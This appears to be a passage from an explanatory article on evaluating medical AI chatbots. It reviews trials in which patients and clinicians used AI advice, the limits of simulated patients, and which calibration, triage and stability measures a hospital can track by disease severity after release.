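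The models in this study date from 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNA, in *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, that current models are significantly better at answering health questions. That may well have reduced the first drop, since a better model can ask for missing details, but it doesn't show that people now remember and follow correct advice. The triage tests of newer models described earlier can't show this either, because they involved no real users. The study's participants also had invented illnesses, and someone with real symptoms might read a reply more carefully, or be too frightened to take it in.

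Simulated patients cannot replace human participants. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, it chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. How well it named conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well people did. IMCBench also used a model to play its patients, which limits what it can show about how people would respond to advice on malignant lesions.

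### Newer trials with patients and clinicians

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied more than 10,000 patient visits to a Chinese hospital. They offered a random half of participating physicians' patients a chatbot to use before their appointment, and 17% of that half used it. The chatbot usually attached warnings to medication but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%.

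Unlike many of Bean and colleagues' participants, these patients seem to have used the chatbot's advice in making a decision, although a physician still had the final say. They also said they were less likely to follow the physician's advice. The researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term, but they did not report the effects by severity, so it is unclear whether the extra tests went to the patients who needed them.

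Professionals can ignore good advice as well. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a language model that checked their notes. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious kind of alert. They considered its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of these cases, but the officers followed it fully in only 19.5% and partly in another 57.3%. The experts judged the officers' response unjustified in 72% of the cases.

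Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the model and in 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with anything from a moderate benefit to a slight harm. The trial was far too small to measure rare, severe harm. The researchers report that detecting modest differences in outcomes such as death or hospital admission could take more than 100,000 patients.

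Other clinicians follow advice they should reject. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. The invitation didn't warn them that the model would sometimes be wrong. The model's help made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on its mistakes. A hospital therefore can't assume that a physician will catch the 20% of severe cases that the model in our example gets wrong.

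### What to track after release

An update can change a model that passed the severity test before release. The 300 clean cases came from the older version, so the count for the rule of three starts again. The company should rerun the test before releasing each update and include some new cases, because the old ones may have entered the training data. Once patients are using the model, the hospital or company should track at least five quantities separately for mild and severe disease.

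| Quantity in each severity stratum | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of patients | The case mix has changed |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | Errors in confidence that cancel out overall |
| Under-triage and over-triage in full replies | Advice that has become too weak or too cautious |
| Share of answers that change after an update or rewording | Instability behind an unchanged average |
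| Share of patients who got the recommended care in time | Correct advice that people missed or ignored |

The fourth quantity is the flip rate. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani et al., 2026) measured it by rewording the instructions to models that extract information from medical records. The researchers found that a model could appear well calibrated and still change its answers when the instructions changed. They work for a company that sells such a system, and they did not study advice to patients. But a hospital that edits a chatbot's instructions faces the same risk.

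Severe cases are easy to miss in routine checks. If they make up 5% of conversations, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten, so reviewers should sample each severity level separately. They should also follow up some of the people the chatbot advised to stay at home, because a patient who wrongly believes a melanoma is harmless may not see a doctor for months, and until then the hospital's records will show no error.

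User ratings cannot replace this follow-up. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), physicians found clear differences between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in accuracy and in how well their answers conveyed urgency, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. The lay sample was tiny, but patients generally can't tell which warnings are missing from a reply.

Reporting standards for diagnostic tests already cover part of what a hospital needs. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, recommends describing how severe the disease was among participants and how accuracy varied between subgroups, according to Usher-Smith and colleagues. Chatbot developers could publish the same information and add calibration at each level of severity. A hospital would then be able to compare the test cases with its own patients.

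Some legal rules address risks other than inaccurate confidence. According to Chen and colleagues, California's Assembly Bill 489, which became law in October 2025, prohibits AI companies from implying that a licensed professional is providing the care. A chatbot could comply with that rule and still be badly overconfident about severe disease. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more relevant because it considers how urgent a case is. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, an earlier test of GPT-4 and Llama-3, treated a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation in a time-critical emergency as something that only a medical device should provide. That distinction determines which software needs regulating, but it doesn't set how accurate the software's confidence must be.

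### Why run the test at all

A severity test lets evaluators examine dangerous cases before any patient is at risk. If 5% of patients have a severe disease, a trial would need 6,000 patients to include 300 severe cases, and the model's mistakes could harm some of those patients. Evaluators can instead write 300 severe vignettes, including diseases that a single clinic might not see for years. No trial described here was large enough to examine dangerous cases adequately.

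Failing the test is also more informative than passing it. A model that is overconfident by 45 points on clearly written severe cases is unlikely to do better with vague or incomplete messages. Evaluators should first check whether the answer format caused the failure, since format strongly affects triage results. If it didn't, a hospital has good reason to reject the model.

A model's answers can become more stable while its advice remains dangerous, so it is risky to treat a pass as proof of safety. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, removed nearly all the randomness from a commercial model's answers to Japanese symptom vignettes. The answers became more consistent, but the model still under-triaged cases with red flags.

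Even the perfectly calibrated model in our example would make 80 errors in severe cases for every 1,000 patients at the second clinic. If the hospital treated a stable result as proof of safety and stopped having clinicians review the model's advice, nobody could catch those errors. A stable result is a good reason to begin a supervised trial in which clinicians review every case with a plausible dangerous diagnosis, including cases where the model is confident that nothing is wrong.
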